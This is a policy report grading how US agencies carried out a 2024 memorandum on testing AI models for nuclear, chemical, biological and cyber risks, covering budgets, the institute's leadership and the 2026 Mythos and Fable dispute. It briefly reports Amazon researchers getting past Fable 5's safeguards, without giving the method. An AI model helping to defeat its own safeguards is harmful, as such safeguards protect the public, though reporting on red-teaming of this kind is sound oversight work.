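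The department had a good case for an exemption from the order, because testing a model for danger is different from relying on it for government work. Without an exemption, the order would have ended the best-documented nuclear-risk tests because of a dispute that was not about testing. Such tests need the consent of both the company and the government, and in this case the government was threatening to withdraw.

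The Energy Department could also seek access to models through its agreement with the Commerce Department, under which Commerce was to negotiate access for both. In return, the Energy Department promised to tell Commerce about its classified cloud-based test facilities and try to accommodate requests to use them. It also promised to brief Commerce staff on classified results where necessary. In both cases the staff needed clearances and a need to know. The agreement runs until August 2029 unless either department leaves, which requires 30 days' notice.

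### The plan for chemical and biological tests

For chemical and biological threats, Biden first required a joint roadmap, due on 22 May 2025, rather than a model test by the department. The department's pilot project was due two months later.

The approach was slower partly because it was less obvious which parts of the work needed to be secret. No law makes all information about biological weapons secret from the start, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant science is also ordinary medicine or industrial chemistry. The institute's unclassified tests in 2024 had covered practical laboratory skills, and DualChem later showed that testers can ask fairly sensitive chemistry questions without using government secrets.

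Classified tests could include information about what particular groups are trying to do and where they get stuck. Testers need this information to judge how dangerous a model's answer is, because a modest hint about the step that has defeated a terrorist group could add much more danger than a very good explanation of an easy step.

DHS was to supply that information and help judge the feasibility of proposed tests, interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risks. The word "feasibility" suggests that the White House was not sure all the tests could work. The roadmap also had to cover sustainable ways of carrying out the tests, which makes sense because new models appear every few months and few specialists have the right clearances.

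The department already had some experience to build on. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a partnership to study the biological capabilities of OpenAI's models. The laboratory had also set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group. Both came before the memorandum, so they do not count as the pilot.

### The risk of looking like a weapons programme

The White House asked for safeguards in the chemical and biological roadmap to prevent tests from being mistaken for weapons work, but did not ask for them in the nuclear tests. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, so it is not surprising when a US nuclear weapons laboratory asks questions about nuclear weapons.

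The United States has nuclear weapons but has promised not to have chemical or biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows work on protection against them. Section 3.3 of the memorandum mentions neither treaty, but they explain much of its caution.

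A written test is unlikely to break either treaty, because it produces no chemical or germ and its purpose is to find out what defenders should worry about. Checking whether a model's answer would work in practice is more difficult. The most convincing check would be to follow the instructions in a laboratory, which could mean making something the treaties ban. Testers can avoid this by having experts grade the answers on paper, or by using a harmless substitute, as the institute recommended in its draft guidance. Both methods leave some doubt about whether the dangerous version would have worked.

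Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because a model that testers had trained to answer questions about weapons as well as possible would be useful to a weapons programme. Biden asked for fine-tuning in the nuclear tests but did not mention it for the chemical and biological ones.

Secrecy makes suspicion harder to dispel. The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no international body of inspectors. If another government learned that an American weapons laboratory was secretly testing AI on questions about germs, it would have to trust the American explanation. It could also give the same explanation to hide a weapons programme of its own.

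The agencies could reduce these risks by recording the defensive purpose of each test in advance, having treaty lawyers review it, and keeping the testers away from laboratories that handle dangerous agents. They could also publish the rules for the tests while keeping the questions secret. These steps take time, which is a fair reason to write the roadmap before starting the pilot. The drawback was that the White House set no date for testing any model, while companies kept releasing new ones.

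### Looking for the roadmap and the pilot

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) reports that the three agencies responsible for the roadmap joined an interagency taskforce on testing AI for national security in November 2024. The institute had set up the taskforce, which gave the agencies a place to discuss the roadmap. No roadmap has appeared in public, but the memorandum required the agencies to share it only with the national security adviser, so they could have finished it on time without anyone outside the government knowing.

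The pilot should be easier to find, because facilities and staff cost money. The overviews and counterterrorism chapters of the NNSA's nonproliferation budgets for 2026 and 2027 do not describe one. They give the Nuclear Threat Science programme the lead on AI and weapons of mass destruction. That term normally includes chemical and biological weapons, but the work they describe is nuclear and radiological. This is only weak evidence that the pilot does not exist, because the department could have paid for it from another part of its budget or kept it classified.

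Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The order told the energy secretary to build a platform combining AI with the department's supercomputers and laboratories. The NNSA then asked companies and universities for ideas on classified environments for developing and using AI, with answers due by 23 January 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A secure computer that can run a private model for research can also run it for a chemical or biological test, so the mission might provide some of the infrastructure that Biden wanted. But the NNSA was still asking for ideas six months after the pilot was due, and the areas it listed did not include testing models for weapons risks.

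NIST also joined the mission, through an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science. ExecutiveGov contrasted this agreement with the one the two departments signed in 2024, which covered safe and secure AI and the assessment of risks to public safety. NIST's announcement of the newer agreement is about accelerating innovation. Both kinds of work can go on at once, but the newer agreement is not evidence that anyone was testing models for chemical or biological dangers.

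The roadmap, the pilot and the support that DHS was to give to classified tests all get the grade "no public evidence". DHS had helped the institute with its biology tests of o1, but those were unclassified. A budget line, a facilities contract or a mention in congressional testimony would be enough to raise the pilot's grade. The most likely evidence for the roadmap would be a later document that cites it.

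## Sharing results and warning developers

Tests were spread across the institute, the NSA and the Energy Department, so each agency might hold only part of the evidence about a model. For example, the NSA might find that a model could break into well-defended networks, while the institute found that the model's safeguards were easy to get past. Together, those findings would be more worrying than either alone. The memorandum therefore also gave the institute the jobs of collecting other agencies' results and passing serious warnings to developers.

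### What the two rules required

Any agency that ran or funded AI safety tests had to send the results to the institute within 30 days of their "completion". The White House did not define the word, which matters for long projects. The NNSA, for example, red-teamed Claude models for about a year. The institute should have received results throughout that year if the NNSA counted each round as a separate evaluation, but if it counted the whole year as one, it could wait until a month after the end, by which time Anthropic had released newer models.

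The warning rule required a finding that someone could use a dual-use model to harm public safety significantly, but Biden did not define significant harm or set a deadline for telling the developer. The institute was the "primary" contact for these warnings, so other agencies could still warn the developer directly.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were:

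- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- DHS, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members agreed to develop tests and benchmarks together and to run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. Their work also covered critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which were not on the memorandum's list. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced in December that it was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). The task force could have made the 30-day rule easier to follow, because specialists who design a test together learn much of the result before anyone writes a formal report.

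The task force continued after the change of administration. In May 2026 NIST updated its original announcement to report that TRAINS had kept growing under the renamed institute and had participants from more than ten agencies. A day later, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described TRAINS as a "new multi-agency task force" that would test the companies' models, but the institute had set it up in 2024. Evaluators from across the government could take part in the tests and give feedback through the task force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

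Very little of the task force's work is public. NIST's announcement and its update do not name any test or benchmark that TRAINS has finished. Staff from several member agencies helped the institute test o1 in late 2024, the kind of cooperation TRAINS was created for, though they may have arranged it outside the task force.

### How sharing could break down

Secrecy was the most obvious obstacle, since agencies had to share results only as far as the rules on classified and controlled information allowed. An agency could send a short summary, wait until somebody at the institute had the right clearance, or send nothing. From a summary, the institute might learn that a model had helped with an attack, but not enough to advise the developer.

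The NNSA's list of warning signs for the nuclear classifier avoided this problem, but the NNSA gave it directly to Anthropic. An agency that already works closely with a company has little practical need for the institute as a go-between, and the NSA reportedly had Anthropic engineers working inside the agency by June 2026.

The institute also had no way to punish an agency that shared results late or not at all. It chaired the task force but had no authority over the NSA or the Energy Department, so it could only complain to the White House. Rivalry may have made agencies less willing to share, since an agency that wanted to control testing had a reason to keep its best findings to itself. In spring 2026 the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides were fighting over who should control AI testing, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with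 itself*.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The government's dealings with Anthropic in spring 2026 were the best public test of the single channel while the memorandum was still in force. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more companies, so they could repair their systems first.

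When Anthropic proposed adding another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company named in news reports denied any such ties.

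Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened export controls over this. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecommunications firm's access without needing a threat.

These concerns were close to what the warning rule covered, since officials thought a model's hacking ability was dangerous and wanted its developer to limit access. But in the published accounts, the company dealt with "the administration" or the White House, and nobody reports that the institute delivered the message. The Defense Department had also made communication harder by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. AEI's *A new AI model just changed the cybersecurity game* partly blames that decision for the government's surprise at Mythos.

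### The order of 12 June

The more serious clash came a week after Trump rescinded the memorandum, when the warning rule no longer applied. It still shows how the government communicated with a developer whose model it thought was dangerous.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Two days after the release, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

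On 12 June senior officials held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) names seven officials who joined at least some of the calls, including Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross. None of the seven worked at the institute. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat in any detail.

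David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Amodei then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

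The Congressional Research Service was almost certainly referring to this when it wrote that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. The order covered two models, though, and it banned foreign users. Anthropic complied by shutting both models down completely.

### The legal authority

Lutnick used export control law, which is separate from the institute's voluntary agreements. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce Department regulation lets officials inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that those exports will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China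 or Russia. Lutnick warned of that risk in his letter, according to Freifeld (2026) of Reuters.

The department often sends private "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown thought treating access to a model as an export was also novel. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

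Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had bypassed the consultation the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked who had tested the models, when anyone had first raised concerns with the developer, and "through what channel". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

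### What the institute did

A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the company had tested Fable with the government before release and received approval to deploy it. Transformer reported that the institute also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but described the institute as "only peripherally involved" in the decision to shut it down. Cai and Haslett reported that officials asked the NSA about Amazon's findings.

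Kessler's testimony suggests that the institute had a larger role. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the institute's job. His account and Transformer's can both be true. The institute may have reported that the models were very good at hacking, and more senior officials may have decided what to do about Amazon's jailbreak. No public assessment settles the question.

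The institute was more visible once talks began. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models at the G7 summit, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross also held technical meetings, and he and Bessent disagreed over whether the Treasury had become too involved.

Much of the dispute was about whether weaker models could do what Amazon had made Fable do, a question the institute was well equipped to answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The institute could have run the comparison itself before the government acted, and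 both sides would have had more reason to trust the result.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said the institute had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Under the memorandum's old sharing rule, an agency that finished testing Fable on its release date would have had until 9 July to send the institute its results.

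### One contact or several

Having the institute as a single contact saves work. If ten agencies each dealt separately with the five developers that had testing agreements, they would need 50 working relationships. Going through the institute would take 15, one for each agency and developer. Developers would answer the same questions less often and send their secrets to fewer places. Some officials thought Executive Order 14409 gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

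Having a single office also makes responsibility clearer. Anthropic says it had the government's approval for Fable, but three days after the release, different officials demanded its removal. One office with a record of the earlier tests could have explained what had changed. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had to ask who would decide whether to restore access.

One argument for having several contacts is that they bring different expertise. An NSA specialist can answer an engineer's questions about an attack better than someone relaying a summary, and Bessent knew what a cyberattack could do to banks. Direct contact is also faster. Amazon's warning reached the cabinet and led to an order in about a day, although that left little time to check the evidence.

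Having several contacts with a developer also gives the government a backup when one relationship fails. After the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, Bessent's concerns about Mythos and the support of Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, helped reopen communication with the company. If the Pentagon had been the only contact, the quarrel might have cut off the government's information about Mythos. Relying only on the institute would also have been risky, because it was changing directors the month Mythos Preview appeared.

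The best arrangement is probably for specialists to talk to developers directly while one office keeps the records and issues formal warnings. The memorandum's wording allowed this. Anthropic's promises after the dispute do less to ensure it, because the company agreed to report serious jailbreaks to "appropriate government counterparts" without naming a lead office.

### The grades for sharing and warning

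The 30-day sharing task gets the grade "no public evidence". TRAINS gave the agencies a way to share results, and some agencies worked on the institute's own tests. But no public record shows an agency sending the institute the results of a separate evaluation. Such transfers could easily have stayed private. A dated log of what the institute received would raise the grade, even if the results remained secret.

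The rating for the warning task is also "no public evidence". The institute reported security flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, but a product flaw is different from a finding that a model's abilities could seriously harm the public. The dispute over Mythos Preview came closest to such a finding while the rule was in force, and the White House appears to have handled it directly. Officials may never have made the formal determination that would have triggered the institute's duty. The 12 June order does not count against the institute, because the duty had ended a week earlier.

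## Keeping the institute staffed, funded and led

To carry out the memorandum, the institute needed to keep testers, funding and a director in place as new models appeared. In subsection (c), the White House told the Commerce Department to establish "an enduring capability" for leading unclassified tests of models before their release. Biden set no deadline for this, and only Congress could appropriate the money.

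### Ten million dollars a year

Biden signed the memorandum early in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. The institute had relied in 2024 on money taken from other NIST work. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) reported that Congress had cut funding for NIST's research programmes from $890 million to $857 million, and that NIST planned to move up to $10 million of the $857 million to the institute. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing in May 2024 that the work would be "very, very tough" without more money for the institute. Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reported that the cuts had already forced NIST to freeze hiring.

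In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), the Biden administration asked for an extra $47.7 million and 44 posts for AI research, testing and standards. The institute would have received part of that increase. Congress instead kept NIST's research budget at $857 million, so the institute began work on the memorandum with at most $10 million again.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), Trump's first budget request for the agency, sought no increases for any part of it and proposed cutting 579 posts from its research account. The paragraph on AI discusses American "dominance" but does not mention the institute. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts and set aside $10 million for the institute.

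The administration changed course a year later. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, it asked for another $16 million and 34 posts for the institute, which would have raised its budget to $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million was for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the total as $28 million, apparently because they included an inflation adjustment of almost $1 million that covered all of NIST's AI work.

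| Fiscal year | Money for the institute | Increase requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million, taken from other NIST research | None, because the institute did not exist when NIST made its request |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million | $47.7 million and 44 posts for AI across NIST, including the institute |
| 2026 | $10 million ($11 million by NIST's count) | None |
| 2027 | Still reported as $10 million a year in November 2026 | $16 million and 34 posts for the institute |

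The British institute has far more money. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026 put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Even $27 million would have been a third of that. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two governments' spending, because the NSA and the Energy Department pay for their own tests. But most of the leading developers are American, so the US institute arguably needed the larger budget.

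### Hiring and keeping staff

Elizabeth Kelly left as director in February 2025, a year after her appointment. Trump had frozen most federal hiring on his first day in office, and his administration then dismissed many recent recruits across the government. The dismissals were a particular threat to the institute because it had been hiring for only about a year.

NIST's budgets show the effect on the agency as a whole. The research account paid for the equivalent of 2,490 full-time employees in fiscal year 2023 and 2,218 in 2025, a fall of 11%. These totals do not show how many of the people who left had worked at the institute.

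A shortage of money does not seem to have been the only problem. NIST had 81 AI posts in 2025 but filled the equivalent of only 67, and it committed $38 million of its $51 million AI budget. It planned to raise its AI staff to 82 full-time equivalents in 2026. These numbers cover all of NIST's AI work, so the institute's own staff must have been smaller.

The 34 posts requested for 2027 give some idea of what the institute lacked. They included five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking, with salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would have allowed pay as high as the vice president's, which suggests that some lawmakers doubted such salaries could attract experts from AI companies.

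NIST also told Congress that the institute aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if it got the extra money, and four if it didn't. The June 2026 order to stop publishing put even the lower target in doubt.

### The new name and mission

By June 2025, NIST itself had few permanent leaders. In the slides *NIST Announcements*, acting director Burkhardt (2025) named seven other senior officials, six of whom also held acting posts. Burkhardt also announced Lutnick's plan to turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick argued that censorship and regulation in the name of national security had held innovators back.

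The renamed institute stayed inside NIST. Its new job was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The point-of-contact language closely follows Biden's wording, while "harnessing and securing" gives as much weight to using AI as to protecting people from it.

In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the institute a larger role in competition with China, including evaluating Chinese models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, also lists national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities, so the administration had not abandoned the memorandum's main concerns.

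By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy;
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

None of the five is explicitly about finding dangerous abilities in American models before release, although the institute was still doing that work. The 2027 budget request describes the institute's testing duties more fully, so they can be compared with those in the memorandum.

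| Subject in the memorandum | Place in the later mission |
|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Kept |
| Cyber tests | Kept |
| Biological and chemical tests | Kept |
| System autonomy | Not named |
| Privacy, discrimination and other civil rights risks | Dropped |
| Freedom of expression | Kept in a different form, as AI that "protects free speech and American values" |
| Harassment, impersonation and other societal risks | Dropped |

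Some work on autonomy continued even though it had been left out. In October 2026 the institute helped write the practices for handling AI agents that do things their users did not intend.

Lutnick could change the institute's priorities but could not cancel the president's memorandum, which remained in force for another year. This made little practical difference to civil rights testing, because Biden had asked for it only "as appropriate", and Lutnick's officials could decide that no such tests were appropriate. They had less freedom over societal risks, which Biden had expressly listed among the topics for the guidance.

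The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was in use by October 2026. ABC News reported that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. There is no public sign that the renaming changed the tests.

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute. Axios wrote that he was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), however, reported that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still in the hiring process. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

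The official did not give a reason in that account. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the decision to Burns's ties to Anthropic, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cited a report in The Hill that the White House had forced Burns out over those ties. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology less than two months earlier.

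A former Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest in judging the company's models, but the institute could have kept him out of those tests. Paul Christiano's earlier work at OpenAI had not disqualified him. If the reports are right, the quarrel with Anthropic probably mattered more than industry ties in general.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall was director when the institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after about three months in the job. An official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in its April statement the department had called Fall simply the institute's "next Director".

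Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, then became acting director. Lutnick had sworn him in as head of NIST only three weeks earlier, so he was still learning to run the agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the institute still had none on 8 November, sixteen weeks later.

A testing body can work for a while without a permanent director, and the institute did. But developers need to know who can promise to protect their models, and an acting director may be reluctant to make promises that a successor would have to keep. The vacancy also left the institute without a full-time advocate in the arguments over Executive Order 14409.

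### Closer White House control

The White House apparently became involved in running the institute well before the vacancy. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him, according to a senior Commerce Department official quoted by the news site The Information and cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 12 October, Reuters relayed The Information's report that three senior institute officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters did not name the officials.

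The Associated Press added on 8 November that the White House had recently asked institute officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Neither report shows whether the three officials had moved. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

Leadership of AI policy at the White House also changed in early October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run the office of the national cyber director until the Senate decided whether to confirm Kirsten Davies for that post.

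It is unclear whether Clayton also took over Cairncross's role in managing the institute. If he did, the country's intelligence chief would help run the unclassified tests that Biden had assigned to a civilian standards agency.

The administration's case for closer control is practical. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Some evidence supports this. The institute seems to have tested Fable 5 shortly before the government forced the model offline in June, but reportedly played only a marginal role in that decision. PYMNTS reported that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the institute among the agencies involved. Some people also told the Associated Press that working closer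 to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

The timing weakens this argument, because both events came after Lutnick had reportedly invited the two White House officials to help run the institute. The administration can reply that an invitation to share management differs from having the institute's leaders in the building, but it has not explained why better communication requires staff to report to the White House.

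Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Political pressure could also hurt a company, since an administration in a dispute with Anthropic, for example, might want Anthropic's models to do badly.

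Some White House direction is normal. Biden chose the risks the institute had to test for and had it report its findings to his national security adviser. A president needs to hear about dangerous models quickly, and voters can hold him responsible for the priorities he sets. Direction becomes dangerous when the people scoring a model answer to officials who have already decided what they want to do about it. Publication would let outsiders look for signs of interference, but the halt in publication since June has removed much of that protection.

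The institute also has few formal protections. Its director serves at the commerce secretary's discretion, and the bills that would put it into law have not passed. The organisation charts in NIST's 2026 and 2027 budget submissions do not show the institute.

### The grade for the lasting capability

The task of establishing a lasting capability is graded "partly done". By the time Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, the institute had survived a change of president and completed more than 40 evaluations. It had agreements with five leading developers, and the administration was asking Congress to more than double the institute's budget. This is better than many people would have predicted in early 2025.

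However, the institute had not become secure. It had the same $10 million a year as in 2024, although developers were releasing models much faster. It had lost two directors, one of them within days, and a commerce secretary could still close it without asking Congress. The vacancy and the moves towards the White House later in 2026 came too late to affect the grade. The institute could test models throughout the memorandum's life, so a more generous reader could call the task done on time, but that gives too little weight to the word "enduring".

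## What ended the mandate and what replaced it

Trump ended the testing mandate in two steps. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a secret process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Three days later he rescinded the memorandum through NSPM-11. The memorandum had bound federal agencies until then, though probably few of them were sure that the White House wanted them to carry it out.

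### The memorandum's status after January 2025

Executive Order 14148, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, revoked Executive Order 14110 but not the memorandum, so the testing deadlines still applied. But in the same order, Trump told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The recommendations were due on 6 March 2025, thirteen days after the National Security Agency and the Energy Department were supposed to have their testing capabilities ready. The recommendations are not public.

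Trump began a second review on 23 January with Executive Order 14179. He told officials to examine everything the government had done under Executive Order 14110, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any of their own actions that conflicted with his AI policy. The memorandum arguably fell within this review, because Biden had commissioned it in section 4.8 of the revoked order, but an agency head could not cancel a president's memorandum. NIST had begun the institute's draft guidance under the same order, however, so officials could have withdrawn the draft while the memorandum still required them to finish it.

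The White House does not seem to have publicly clarified the memorandum's status over the next sixteen months. The repeal is the best evidence that it remained in force, since Trump would otherwise have had nothing to rescind. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* also describes the memorandum as the policy that governed AI in national security from 2024 until it was replaced.

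The memorandum was still in force in spring 2025, but that did not make it a priority. Officials planning the year's work knew that Trump had revoked its parent executive order and might soon rescind the memorandum too. The NNSA kept testing AI models for nuclear risks and repeated Biden's wording in its June budget request, but another agency could have waited to see what Trump decided.

### What the repeal removed

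Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 is a single sentence that "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump did not define "associated guidance". The phrase almost certainly covers the companion framework on governance and risk, which told agencies how to judge AI systems for national security uses. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the institute's draft on misuse, which cites the memorandum but began under a different order. Developers can follow the draft either way, because it was always voluntary.

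The repeal took effect immediately, but the rules to replace those agencies had lost were not due for 90 days. Officials had until 3 September to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems and a new classified annex.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 called the 2024 memorandum outdated and gave two reasons for scrapping it: "ideological mandates" that slowed the adoption of AI, and a dangerous dependence on single vendors. Neither reason applies much to section 3.3. Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent is not ideological, and the testing tasks did not require any agency to buy from a particular vendor. Trump's officials may have objected to the passage on civil rights risks, but the institute was already free to ignore it. The White House therefore seems to have ended the testing tasks because they were part of a document it disliked for other reasons.

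Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, compared with 26 for Biden's memorandum, and left out the commerce secretary. He named no office as the contact for companies that want their models tested. Agencies only have to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies when practicable. The published text does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and it requires no yearly report on dangerous models, though the classified annex may cover some of this.

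NSPM-11 requires testing mainly for AI that the government uses. It assigned standard test methods to the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence. Officials also had to write a plan for more computing power by 3 September, which the White House wanted to include an "AI test range" for national security uses if Congress provided the money. The Energy Department, which had led nuclear testing under the 2024 memorandum, was to help companies secure their technology and to apply AI to national security work through the Genesis Mission.

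The repeal did not close the institute, which the memorandum had not created. NIST kept its statutory functions, and the agreements with developers, including the three announced in May, did not depend on the memorandum. The institute was no longer under a presidential order to test for particular dangers, but it could still do so if the commerce secretary wanted it to and developers agreed.

### How a review works under Executive Order 14409

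The new order grew out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Trump instead chose a voluntary review of new models before release. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the version he signed limits it to 30.

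Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and DHS (through CISA) until 1 August 2026 to design the process. They had to consult several other officials, including NIST's director. The order does not mention the institute. The process has five steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
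2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is above the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies had to consult NIST's director about the design, but the NSA director does not have to consult anyone at NIST about a particular model. For that consultation, the order lists the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and the Defense Department.

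The 30-day limit on access applies to models already deemed "covered". The NSA presumably has to examine a model before deciding whether it is covered, and the order sets no time limit for that decision. If the decision took two weeks, the government could have the model for 44 days in total. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered one day of access would still be following the order.

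Many accounts of the fourth step wrongly tie officials' access to a model's public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the access as coming 30 days before public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also refers to release to the public. The difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, officials could have it from 1 September, 30 days before the banks. If the 30 days ran back from the public release, officials might not see the model until 1 November, a month after the banks.

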